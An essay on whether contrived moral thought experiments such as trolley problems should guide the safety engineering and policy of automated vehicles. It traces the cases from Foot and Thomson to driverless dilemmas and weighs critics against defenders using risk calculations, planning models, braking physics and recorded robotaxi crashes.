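# Whether Contrived Moral Thought Experiments Should Inform Safety Engineering and Policy

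## What are contrived moral thought experiments, and how did they enter decisions about safety?

A moral thought experiment is an invented case meant to draw a moral judgment from the reader. The most famous family of these cases dates to 1967, when the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who could spare five people by steering at one. From about 2015, journalists, psychologists and philosophers widely applied the same pattern to automated vehicles, which software drives, at least under set conditions. Some philosophers, psychologists and engineers object that such puzzles are a poor basis for decisions about safety. Defenders reply that these critics misunderstand the puzzles' purpose.

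The transport engineer Goodall (2016) describes a typical contrived moral thought experiment in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. A self-driving car is heading for a tunnel when a child, hidden until then by a rock, darts out in front of it. The car brakes at once, but its software calculates that if it stays on the road, it will still hit the child and probably kill him. If it swerves while braking, it will hit the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger. The question is whether the car should swerve.

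Any one element of this story could happen, but the story is contrived because the reader has to accept so many stipulations, which are facts that the writer of a case declares true and the reader may not question. The car has only two options, although Goodall points out that a real one might swerve as far as it could without touching the wall and leave the child a chance to get clear. The software can predict, more or less, how each option will end, and somebody will be harmed whatever happens. The story also excludes what came before and after, so the reader isn't supposed to ask why the car was approaching the tunnel at that speed, or what would follow if ten thousand other cars ran the same rule next year. Even the car's "choice" is partly a figure of speech, since the people who wrote the software settled the car's behaviour, perhaps years before the crash.

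In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, the philosopher Keeling (2019) defines a trolley case by four conditions: the vehicle must choose one of two actions, it knows the consequences of each, each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and no action satisfies the interests of all of them. If a driver, a bystander or a doctor replaces the vehicle, the conditions describe trolley cases in general, in which harm is unavoidable and the only choice is who suffers it. A driverless dilemma is a trolley case in which an automated vehicle must choose whom to hit. Keeling's conditions don't require that anyone die, so a choice between breaking one person's wrist and breaking another's would qualify, but nearly every example involves death.

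### Foot's tram and Thomson's surgeon

The tram entered philosophy as a side example in an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) examined a doctrine that Catholic writers used to distinguish permissible operations from forbidden ones. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to aim at that harm, either for its own sake or as a means. On this view, a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's womb, foreseeing that the fetus will die, but may not crush a child's skull during labour to save the mother. To test whether the difference between aiming and foreseeing explained people's judgments, Foot compared cases that had the same number of lives at stake but that people judged differently.

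In one case, a judge faces rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. He does not know who did it, but he can save the five by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, with five workmen on one track and a single workman on the other. The tram will kill anyone in its way. Both the judge and the driver can save five people by causing one death, but Foot expected her readers to say without hesitation that the driver should steer for the one, and to be appalled by the judge. Double effect can explain the difference, because the judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver would be delighted if the man on the track escaped.

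Foot rejected that explanation with a further case. Five hospital patients will die unless the staff make a certain gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. His death would help no one and nobody would intend it, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concluded that the most important distinction here is between the duty not to injure people and the weaker duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge and the hospital would be injuring one person to help others.

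Foot mentioned killing someone for "spare parts" only in passing, and the surgeon case now usually paired with the driver's came a little later. As Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays from 2023, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the puzzle its name. In 1976 she asked why Edward may turn his trolley on to one person to save five, when David, a surgeon, may not cut up one healthy person to save five patients. Thomson (1985), in an article also called *The Trolley Problem*, added details. Two of the patients need a lung each, two need a kidney each and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, and he refuses to donate. Everyone Thomson asked said that the driver may turn and the surgeon may not operate.

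Thomson then changed the trolley case so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by can throw a switch. The passer-by can let five people die without killing anyone, or throw the switch and kill one person. On Foot's account he ought to leave the switch alone, just as the surgeon ought not to operate. Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it, which counted against Foot's account. Kamm (2013) reports in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that by 2008 Thomson had reversed her verdict on the passer-by and accepted Foot's explanation.

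Both women used trolley cases to study moral judgments, not to design vehicles. LaCroix (2022) points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the tram was useful to Foot because people have fewer preconceptions about trams than about abortion. Kamm, who has written extensively on these cases, says they look artificial because philosophers construct them like experiments, so that one theory permits what a rival theory forbids. Lawlor (2021) insists in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that the problem in "the trolley problem" was always how to explain two judgments that seem to conflict, rather than what to do in a single case.

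Foot also acknowledged that her example assumed an unrealistic degree of certainty. The man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel, she wrote, and "in real life the certainties postulated by philosophers hardly ever exist". She assumed certainty anyway because in medicine, and so in some of the abortions she was writing about, an outcome can be so sure that calling it probable would be a quibble. That reason does not apply to road traffic, so a writer who uses the case there needs a different one.

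### The move to the road

The move from philosophy to safety decisions took about twenty years. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, traces it to a 1996 book in which Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its makers had to program it either to rush dying patients to hospital even if that meant running into pedestrians, or never to do so. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, writing about driverless trains, wondered whether trolley cases would be one of the first frontiers for artificial morality. By 2015 Patrick Lin had suggested that the trolley problem might now occur in the real world, and the *Washington Post* had run a headline about driverless cars colliding with it. Goodall suspects that reporters liked the example because it was already well known and offered a stark choice with certain outcomes and an obvious moral.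 By 2019, one headline Nyholm collects reported that experts did not want trolley dilemmas to influence policy on self-driving vehicles.

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) described three situations in which a self-driving car must kill one of two parties: several pedestrians or one passer-by; one pedestrian or its own passenger; several pedestrians or its own passenger. They surveyed Americans online about such choices, and members of the same group later built the Moral Machine, an online game that gathered nearly 40 million responses from around the world.

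Bonnefon and colleagues gave two reasons for taking improbable crashes seriously. They argued that with millions of automated vehicles on the road, even unlikely events are bound to happen, and that programmers would have to include rules for these events even if they never did. The second argument is weaker than it seems, because a rule such as "Brake, and do not swerve into anyone" covers the tunnel case without ranking anyone's life above anyone else's. Lawlor defends a very similar rule. Bonnefon and colleagues also acknowledged that their scenarios contained no uncertainty about outcomes and that a fuller discussion would have to deal with expected risk.

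### Testing a belief and modelling a decision

Much of the quarrel that followed comes from running together two things a person can do with a trolley case.

One use of contrived thought experiments is to test a moral belief. Keeling asks anyone who holds that avoiding harm is all that matters in a collision to imagine a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the skid continue, killing the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and deflecting the skid. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling expects most readers to balk at that, and if they do, something besides the amount of harm must matter to them, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The argument works even if no motorcyclist ever skids in this way.

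Goodall uses a case in a similar way, but to test a policy that an engineer might actually propose. If a vehicle that always maximises overall safety has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet, it will always hit the one with the helmet. Many people would find that unfair, and Goodall infers either that designers should keep some information out of the vehicle's decision or that maximising safety is too simple a goal.

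A person can also treat the case as a model of a decision that someone must make, and build its answer into a system. LaCroix finds this in machine ethics, where researchers have used dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset together with a measure of performance on it, and here a program scores well when its choices match those of most survey respondents. Foot plainly thought there was a right answer for the tram driver, so LaCroix overstates the problem in calling this a category mistake on the ground that a dilemma has no right answer by design. But Foot started from that answer and looked for an explanation of it, so a programmer who builds in the verdict about the driver is using the one part of her argument that she never set out to establish.

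The two uses also differ in how much simplification they allow. Lawlor says that trolley cases are more like laboratory experiments than like models in the social sciences. An experimenter can remove friction to isolate another force, because nobody treats the setup as a forecast. A model-builder also leaves things out, but hopes the model will still behave like the original, so an omission that would be harmless in the laboratory can ruin the result. Kamm can therefore consistently say that looking for extra options would not help philosophers decide between theories, even though it is a large part of an engineer's job.

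### Hazard, risk and expected harm

Engineers describe danger in terms that trolley cases leave out. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a car in a blind spot. Risk covers both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms of an action, each multiplied by its probability. Many analysts call that figure "the risk".

Goodall borrows an illustration from a patent awarded to Google. An automated vehicle has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. It could move into the left lane to see better, at some small danger. The patent lists what might go wrong, with invented magnitudes:

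| What might happen | Magnitude | Probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the vehicle | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits it | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle coming up in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| It hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The four collisions add up to 6.5. Losing some of the sensor information available in the vehicle's current position adds 1.5, for a total of 8, so the vehicle should move only if a view of the light is worth more than 8. Hitting the pedestrian is by far the worst event on the list, but it contributes a third as much as the collision from behind because it is so much less likely. In a trolley case every probability is 1, so only the magnitudes are open to dispute.

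The sizes of the penalties should be justified. Someone had to decide that hitting a pedestrian counts five times as much as colliding with an oncoming vehicle. The same list gives interfering with a planned right turn a penalty of 50, more than all the collisions combined. Calculating expected harm therefore still requires moral judgments, and the two sides disagree partly about whether trolley cases can help with them.

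### The charges and what critics conclude from them

Critics make three main objections to these thought experiments. The first is that trolley cases are falsely precise, because they treat as known what nobody on a road could know. The second is that they neglect risk reduction, because the story begins after slower driving or earlier braking could have prevented the harm. The third is that working on dilemmas takes time and attention away from methods based on evidence.

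*What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) focuses mainly on risk reduction. It calls the trolley case a contrived situation with only bad outcomes, and says the best result is for it never to occur. It argues that if self-driving cars cut road deaths by 90 per cent, they will also cut trolley situations by 90 per cent, but the paper assumes, without showing, that the two fall at the same rate. Goodall's worry about displacement is that critics can dismiss all research on the ethics of automated vehicles by attacking the trolley problem, which is its least realistic example and an easy target.

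The conclusions people draw from such charges vary a good deal in strength. The mildest is that trolley cases should not serve as specifications, meaning that nobody should program a vehicle with the answer to a dilemma. LaCroix argues for this, and some defenders of the cases accept it; Keeling says they are "not a computer programming tool".

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas et al., 2020) draws the stronger conclusion that the cases should not inform design or policy at all. That conclusion would rule out Goodall's helmet example as well as the benchmarks, so showing only that dilemmas make bad specifications is not enough to support it.

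The strongest conclusion critics draw is that discussing the cases does harm. Furey and Hill (2020) make this claim in their title, *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. Critics make a similar claim, with higher stakes, about the ticking bomb, the story in which torturing one prisoner is certain to save many lives. Of the three charges, only displacement leads directly to this conclusion. Establishing it requires evidence about what buyers, engineers and officials did after they heard the story, which analysis of the puzzles themselves cannot provide.

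## Do such dilemmas arise in real driving, and could a vehicle act on an answer?

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, by the psychologist Julian De Freitas with Sam Anthony, Andrea Censi and George Alvarez, argues that driverless dilemmas are too rare to guide engineering or policy, that a driver or vehicle could hardly recognise one in time, and that engineers would struggle to program a response. These claims are independent, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

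Ludden, in *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?*, illustrates the claim that such dilemmas are rare with a car that must hit either a girl on a bicycle or a homeless man on the shoulder of the road. A human driver who suddenly saw them would try to miss both, and would brake before consciously noticing either. De Freitas and his co-authors conclude that the debate about machines making moral decisions in real time is a distraction, since people can't make such decisions either. But the comparison with human reflexes gives that conclusion little support because, as BBC Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* points out, engineers have hours in an office to decide how the software will react.

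Two of the four, Anthony and De Freitas, make a stronger claim about rarity in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019), where they write that there is no evidence that human drivers face instant choices between two fatal outcomes with no alternative. That may be right, but crash reports mostly describe what a vehicle hit and seldom what else the driver could have done, so they would reveal few dilemmas even if dilemmas happened. They also accept that engineers may teach a vehicle to put avoiding pedestrians ahead of avoiding parked cars, which is already a ranking of what to hit, although hardly anyone would dispute it.

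Some critics of trolley cases reject the argument from rarity. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2018) rejects it, as Bonnefon and colleagues do, because rare crashes will happen eventually and the software needs some response to them. So rarity alone doesn't settle the matter. If preparing for a rare event took no effort and had no drawbacks, engineers might as well do it. Whether that is the case depends on how a driving system works.

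### How a driving system decides

Engineers usually divide automated driving into perception, prediction and planning. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object may go next. Planning software compares possible paths for the vehicle and selects one. The vehicle follows that path for only a fraction of a second before the cycle repeats.

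None of the planner's inputs is certain. Goodall imagines a vehicle that estimates a 90 per cent chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. The planner has to decide from these estimates whether to change lanes.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, models such decisions as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The model has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, and a reward or penalty for their results. Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board, a vehicle can only estimate which states are more likely, because its sensors have limited range, objects block their view, and the scene changes slightly while the computer processes a reading. The software therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it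 after every action and observation. A policy assigns an action to each belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software estimates a 10 per cent chance that a pedestrian is about to cross. She then steps up to the kerb, as do 80 per cent of people who are about to cross and 20 per cent of people who are not. The updated probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent. Slowing slightly now adds a little travel time but leaves more room to stop if the next observation raises the probability further.

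Roff draws two objections to trolley cases from this model. One is that the tram driver chooses once between two options, whereas a vehicle makes a sequence of decisions and can brake for a fifth of a second, then reconsider with better information.

Roff's other objection is that a system that learns from rewards would have to meet trolley-like situations hundreds or perhaps thousands of times before it handled them reliably, and these systems learn by making mistakes. She mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times so that it would learn to navigate. Nobody would let a car learn to avoid pedestrians that way. Simulation removes most of this difficulty, since a simulated crash injures nobody, but Roff adds that developers would still have to specify in advance which outcome counts as right, and philosophers don't agree on that. She is correct,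 but this is a poor reason to set trolley cases aside, because developers then need some way to work out which outcomes are better, and defenders offer the cases as a way to do that.

Roff expected vehicle software to make greater use of POMDPs. Many developers have since relied more on large neural networks that learn from recorded driving. The transport consultancy Reed Mobility (2023) describes the general approach as repeated exposure to road scenarios until the system associates what it perceives with the correct driving behaviour. Such a network need not contain a list of states or a belief that an engineer could read, and if it learns only by imitating good drivers, it has no reward either. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to city traffic, a method closer to Roff's description because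 it uses rewards. Roff already acknowledged in 2018 that realistic POMDPs often can't be solved exactly and that engineers approximate the solutions. Her model still fits the problem of acting repeatedly on partial information, which current systems face, but it often describes their internal calculations poorly.

### Recognising a dilemma

A vehicle would have to recognise that it was in a dilemma before it could apply a special rule for dilemmas. Suppose that one emergency in 100,000 is a true dilemma, in which somebody will suffer serious harm whatever the vehicle does. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 per cent of these and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of other emergencies. These figures are invented and generous to the detector.

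In ten million emergencies there would be 100 true dilemmas, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise false alarms in about 10,000 of the other emergencies, so just under 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The rule's value also depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. If the special rule saved one more life than ordinary braking at each true detection, it would save 99 lives. It would lose more than that if just one false alarm in a hundred led to a death that ordinary braking would have prevented, for instance because the vehicle swerved towards one person to spare five who were about to step clear. But the result depends heavily on how common true dilemmas are. If one emergency in 1,000 were a true dilemma, there would be about one false alarm for each true detection, and the rule might be worth having. Rarity therefore matters mainly because it makes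 false alarms outnumber true detections.

Some evidence suggests that sensors would struggle even to recognize a near-crash, which is much easier than recognizing a moral dilemma. In the early 2000s, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted cars with sensors and tried to identify near-crashes automatically from the recordings. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) recounts that when a driver approached a stopped queue at speed and then changed abruptly into an empty turning lane, the data often looked just like a near-crash. The researchers had to watch video of drivers' faces for signs of alarm to tell the difference. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* adds that crash-intervention systems already on sale are saving lives, but that they occasionally detect objects that don't exist and miss ones that do. False alarms are usually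 a nuisance when they only make a car brake, but they would be more dangerous if they could make it steer at somebody.

Identifying the people involved is harder still. Anthony and De Freitas think it unlikely that a vehicle could detect a person's profession, and Robohub asks how it could know how many passengers are in the next car or what condition they are in. A vehicle that lacks such facts cannot act on an answer that depends on them.

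However, the false-alarm problem affects only a vehicle with a separate mode for dilemmas. Goodall proposes a formula that needs no such mode:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

Here X is a path the vehicle could take, each x is something that might happen on that path, s(x) is how severe it would be, and P(x | X) is its probability given the path. The sum is the path's expected harm, and the vehicle takes the path with the lowest sum. The software never has to detect whether it is in a dilemma. Someone still has to choose s, which Goodall calls the most morally difficult part. De Freitas and his co-authors can cite the difficulty of detecting dilemmas as an objection to a rule that begins "in a dilemma", but not to moral argument about how severe different harms are.

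### Himmelreich's argument about control

Even a perfect detector would not help if the vehicle could no longer do anything about the collision. Himmelreich points out that in a trolley case, the collision must be unavoidable while the vehicle still has a meaningful choice over who suffers it. He doubts that real traffic and engineering often allow both.

If the emergency begins with a fault in the vehicle, the fault may well disable steering or braking too, leaving the vehicle no choice to make. If the vehicle is working properly and a pedestrian appears in front of it, the outcome depends on speed and distance. Keeling's summary of the argument is roughly that a car moving slowly enough to choose is unlikely to face a dilemma, while one moving fast enough to face a dilemma probably lacks the control to choose. In his own, slightly different version, Himmelreich grants that a collision might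 be unavoidable at low speed and that the car might have time to choose. But the harms would then be unequal, because the pedestrian might die, while the passenger might only be injured if the car hit a wall. At a speed that would kill the passenger too, he thinks the car would probably not have enough control left to choose.

A rough calculation supports him at low speeds and counts against him at high ones. Suppose that tyres can slow a car, or push it sideways, at 8 metres per second squared, and that getting round an obstacle means moving two metres to the side. The sideways move takes about 0.7 seconds at any speed, so the distance it needs grows in proportion to speed, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 kilometres an hour the car stops in a little over 4 metres and would need about 6 to steer round, so whenever it could steer clear it could also have stopped.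 At 100 kilometres an hour it needs 48 metres to stop but only about 20 to steer round. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the car cannot stop and can still choose where to go. (The calculation leaves out the car's reaction time, which adds the same distance to both manoeuvres, and the need to straighten up after steering, which narrows the gap between them.)

This becomes a dilemma only if there is also somebody in the other path. Even then, the philosopher Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, braking in a straight line is always the least risky response, because of tyre traction and the limited information available to a car. Goodall says that at highway speeds it is often more effective to combine braking with swerving. Both can be right, because Goodall is discussing crashes in general, including those in which the other lane is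 empty. If Davnall is right, a vehicle can respond to a dilemma without ranking victims, although choosing the least risky path is still a moral standard that somebody has to defend.

Goodall's best-known example predates Himmelreich's paper but answers part of it. An automated vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself. It can hit the bus head-on, which would be a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a collision only if the bus corrects its course. That is unlikely, and otherwise the result is a severe off-centre crash between the two.

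Nothing is wrong with the automated vehicle here, and it need not have been speeding, because the bus created the danger. A vehicle can therefore be under control and still be unable to avoid a crash. But Goodall's example isn't a trolley case, because it has three options and the vehicle can only estimate how they will turn out. With invented severities of 100 for leaving the bridge, 60 for the head-on crash and 150 for the off-centre crash, trying to squeeze past has an expected harm of 135 if the bus has a 10 per cent chance of correcting its course. The vehicle should then accept the head-on crash. If that chance rose above 60 per cent, it should try to squeeze past. When Keeling retells the story as a plausible trolley case, he removes the third option and the probabilities, which make the example believable as driving.

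### Crashes on record

Real crashes resemble parts of these thought experiments. In July 2026, a car crossed the double yellow lines on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles and hit the front left of a Waymo robotaxi, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The bridge case begins the same way, but the account describes no choice between victims. In other unavoidable crashes, the vehicle has almost no choice to make. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counts 78 serious Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

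The tunnel case also has a counterpart in real driving. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a large SUV in Santa Monica, California. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) reports that the vehicle braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before it hit her, and that a human driver would apparently have slowed only to 14. A car's kinetic energy varies with the square of its speed, so braking removed about seven-eighths of it. On the rough figures above, steering round her at 17 miles an hour would have needed more road than stopping. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety engineer Koopman questions whether companies should call this crash and another in the same month "unavoidable". If he is right to question it, calling a crash unavoidable is partly a judgment about how much earlier the vehicle should have acted.

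An older crash comes closest to a real choice of victims. In March 2015 a bus driver on the Franschhoek Pass in South Africa swerved on a sharp corner to avoid two cyclists. The bus overturned and three of its passengers died. BBC Science Focus treats this as a rare case of a driver having to choose between two bad options. The crash does show that sparing some people on a road can kill others, which weakens the claim that human drivers never face such dilemmas. But it would be a stretch to say that the driver chose three deaths over two. He had a fraction of a second to react and presumably hoped to keep the bus upright. The police also talked of prosecuting him for negligence, which suggests they were asking whether the crash was avoidable. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a milder case, in which a test driver tried to avoid what he thought would be a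 collision and contributed to another that injured someone.

Both drivers moved harm from one party to another without knowing it. On this evidence, protecting one person in an emergency sometimes endangers another, but examples of a choice between known deaths remain very hard to find.

### Whether a case has to occur to be relevant

Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that automated vehicles will never encounter a trolley case. He sets out what he calls the Not Going to Happen Argument: trolley cases bear on dilemmas in which harm is unavoidable, vehicles will not encounter such dilemmas, and therefore the cases are irrelevant to design. The argument is invalid without the further premise that a kind of case is relevant only if vehicles will encounter it, and Keeling thinks that premise is false.

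Keeling's counterexample is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law assumes that gas particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well. Keeling argues that a trolley case may similarly show how one property of an action, such as killing someone rather than letting him die, affects whether the action is permissible. Real actions on the road can have that property too.

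The analogy with the ideal gas law refutes the missing premise, but it does less to show that trolley cases are useful. Scientists can measure the pressure of a real gas and compare it with the law's prediction, so they know that the law fails at high pressure and low temperature, and roughly by how much. Nobody has an independent measurement of how wrong it is to hit a pedestrian, so there is no similar way to find out where a judgment about an ideal case stops applying. Keeling says only that the hope of carrying such judgments over to real cases is "not unreasonable", and he asks critics for a good reason to think that real cases are radically different. He deals separately with the objection that real cases involve risk.

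In his reply, Keeling also refutes a broader claim than the one he quotes. A preprint by De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez calls avoiding harm the "main safety goal" of any driver, which leaves room for other goals. Keeling takes them to hold that harm is all that matters morally, and he refutes that view with Foot's driver, the surgeon and the skidding motorcyclist. The same passage of the preprint says that improvements in automated vehicles are very unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas. Keeling agrees, but compares the complaint to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver.

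### Judging a system that learns

The last difficulty is that trolley cases seem to call for what engineers call top-down design, in which people write explicit instructions, while much driving software works bottom-up, by learning from examples. Himmelreich sees a risk that ethics and engineering will diverge as a result. Keeling concedes that the objection is decisive against algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return a permitted action. One such algorithm, by the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. A vehicle would rarely have this information, and a learned system has no obvious place for the rule.

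Keeling replies with a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a decision procedure, which is a method for deliberating, and a criterion of rightness, which is whatever makes an action right. A utilitarian can believe that acts are right because they increase welfare and still advise people to follow habits of gratitude and kindness, because those habits increase welfare more than constant calculation would. Likewise, people can judge a neural network by values that nobody wrote into it as rules. Keeling wants philosophers to work out those values and bring them to engineers during design.

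In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the philosophers Basl and Behrends show that such values would enter a learned system through the choice of training data, including how much of it consists of accidents. The designers don't pick a verdict for a single emergency. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree about what data to use. One wants to leave out unavoidable accidents and train for ordinary driving. The other thinks it is extremely important that the car does the right thing in an accident, even if accidents are rare. The first replies that a car trained on so many accidents might drive worse the rest of the time, and so end up in accidents more often.

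Suppose both programmers have considered a trolley case and concluded that they should save as many lives as possible. That principle could still count against training the car to hit one person rather than five. Imagine that a fleet with no accident training has 100 unavoidable crashes a year, with an average of 1.2 deaths in each, while accident training lowers the average to 1 but raises the number of crashes to 130. The first fleet kills 120 people a year and the second kills 130, so the programmers should build the car without accident training, even though it will occasionally drive into the five. Basl and Behrends claim only that the figures could come out this way, and that a choice about one scenario affects behaviour in all the others.

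This supports Keeling's distinction, since the principle guides the design even though the verdict doesn't. But if accidents are left out of training, the system may not respond sensibly to one. LaCroix notes that learned systems could have this problem because crashes are rare in their training data. Engineers could use simulation to test how much accident training is worthwhile.

Designers can also give a system priorities without scripting each crash. Reed Mobility recommends "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of how society expects vehicles to behave. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a framework that ranks road users and reduces the collision risk of each group in order of priority. Nuro, which makes driverless delivery vehicles, has already answered one dilemma. According to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), its safety report says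 that in an unavoidable collision an unoccupied vehicle can put people's safety ahead of its contents. This choice was easy because groceries have no claim to equal treatment, but it shows that a company can adopt an answer in advance when the answer doesn't depend on facts the sensors can't supply.

Keeling's reply works best for values that can be added up. A team that wants to minimise deaths can compare two versions of its software by counting simulated deaths. It is much less clear how the team should apply the distinction between killing and letting die, which Keeling also wants vehicles to respect. Changing the training data will cause some deaths and prevent others, among people nobody can identify beforehand. Neither Foot's driver nor Thomson's surgeon was in that position.

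## What is lost when the outcomes are stipulated?

A trolley case stipulates facts that a vehicle can only estimate: who and what is nearby, what those people will do next, and what a collision would do to their bodies. Critics object to this false precision.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, illustrate the problem with an apparent dilemma. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. A head-on crash would kill all five. The car can avoid the crash only by mounting the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids then examine what information the car could actually have.

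A self-driving car might recognise a truck's type and know its empty weight, but it can't weigh the load. It can only estimate how slippery the road is, and so how hard it can brake. Counting people is also difficult because, as Davnall points out, a car's sensors view a crowd from the side. A car that detects two people on the pavement may be unable to tell whether a third is standing behind them.

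The truck driver might steer back into her lane or brake half a second before the crash, and the pedestrian might step out of the way. Better sensors would help less here, because people react to what the car does. Davnall imagines children who have run into the road and leap back to the pavement just as the car swerves towards it. Where they will be is not yet settled when the car has to choose.

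Injuries are hard to predict even when the speed and angle of a collision are known. Goodall cites research in which a drunk passenger was twice as likely to die as a sober one, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. An average for all pedestrians may therefore be a poor guide to one pedestrian's chances. To make much better predictions, the car would need information about strangers' age and health, which Davnall objects to on privacy grounds.

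### One case worked twice

Suppose a car is approaching five people in its lane, with one person on the pavement beside it. If we treat this as a trolley case, staying in the lane kills the five and swerving kills the one, so swerving results in four fewer deaths.

Now suppose the outcomes are uncertain. If the car brakes in its lane, it will lose much of its speed and some of the five may get clear, so each has a 10 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, it will reach the pedestrian at a higher speed and surprise her, so she has a 70 per cent chance of dying. The expected deaths are 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for braking and 0.7 for swerving, so braking is now better. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can alter the answer.

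| Assumptions | Expected deaths, braking in lane | Expected deaths, swerving | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes stipulated | 5 | 1 | Swerve |
| 10% for each of the five, 70% for the one | 0.5 | 0.7 | Brake |
| 14% for each of the five | 0.7 | 0.7 | Equal |
| 10% each, but seven people in the lane | 0.7 | 0.7 | Equal |
| 10% each, and a second person hidden behind the one | 0.5 | 1.4 | Brake |

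The two options are equal at 14 per cent, so an error of just over four percentage points in one estimate is enough to send the car the wrong way. Miscounting the group by three people would have the same effect. A researcher would need records of about 200 crashes at similar speeds and angles, with similar victims, to measure a 10 per cent risk to within four points with 95 per cent confidence.

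But an error just large enough to change the answer does little harm. If each person's true chance of dying is 15 per cent, braking leads to 0.75 expected deaths and swerving to 0.7. Only a large error does much harm. If the true chance is 30 per cent, braking leads to 0.8 more expected deaths than swerving. A close result is therefore no reason to stop calculating. Relying on the trolley version is a more serious mistake, because it would lead someone to expect swerving to save four lives, when on the estimates above swerving is slightly worse.

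Calculations of risk can be falsely precise too. An engineer who writes down 0.5 and 0.7 may know only that each person's chance of dying is between 5 and 25 per cent. Braking would then lead to anything from 0.25 to 1.25 expected deaths, and the engineer could not tell whether swerving would lead to more or fewer. It might then be sensible to choose the manoeuvre with the more predictable results.

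### Braking in a straight line

Davnall considers a case where a well-maintained car will hit something whether or not it swerves, and neither obstacle is another vehicle. She argues that an ordinary emergency stop is more predictable than swerving.

A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, and it can take only so much force before it starts to slide. Braking and steering both use up that limited grip. A car that swerves must therefore either brake less hard, and so hit at a higher speed, or risk a skid. A skidding car is harder for other people to avoid and less likely to hit things head-on, the kind of impact designers prepare for. Davnall cites figures by D. C. Richards in which a 30-mile-an-hour impact killed 3 per cent of drivers if it was frontal and 25 per cent if their car was struck in the side.

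Davnall describes braking and steering forces as simply adding together, which overstates how much they conflict. The two forces act at right angles, so a tyre that uses 60 per cent of its grip to steer still has about 80 per cent available for braking (0.6² + 0.8² = 1).

Consider a car travelling at 40 miles an hour with somebody 15 metres ahead, and tyres that can slow it by at most 8 metres per second squared. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits that person at about 20 miles an hour. If it uses 60 per cent of its grip to steer, it can move about two and a half metres sideways and hit somebody there at about 25. Research by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, which Davnall quotes, implies that a pedestrian is roughly two and a half times as likely to die at 25 miles an hour as at 19.

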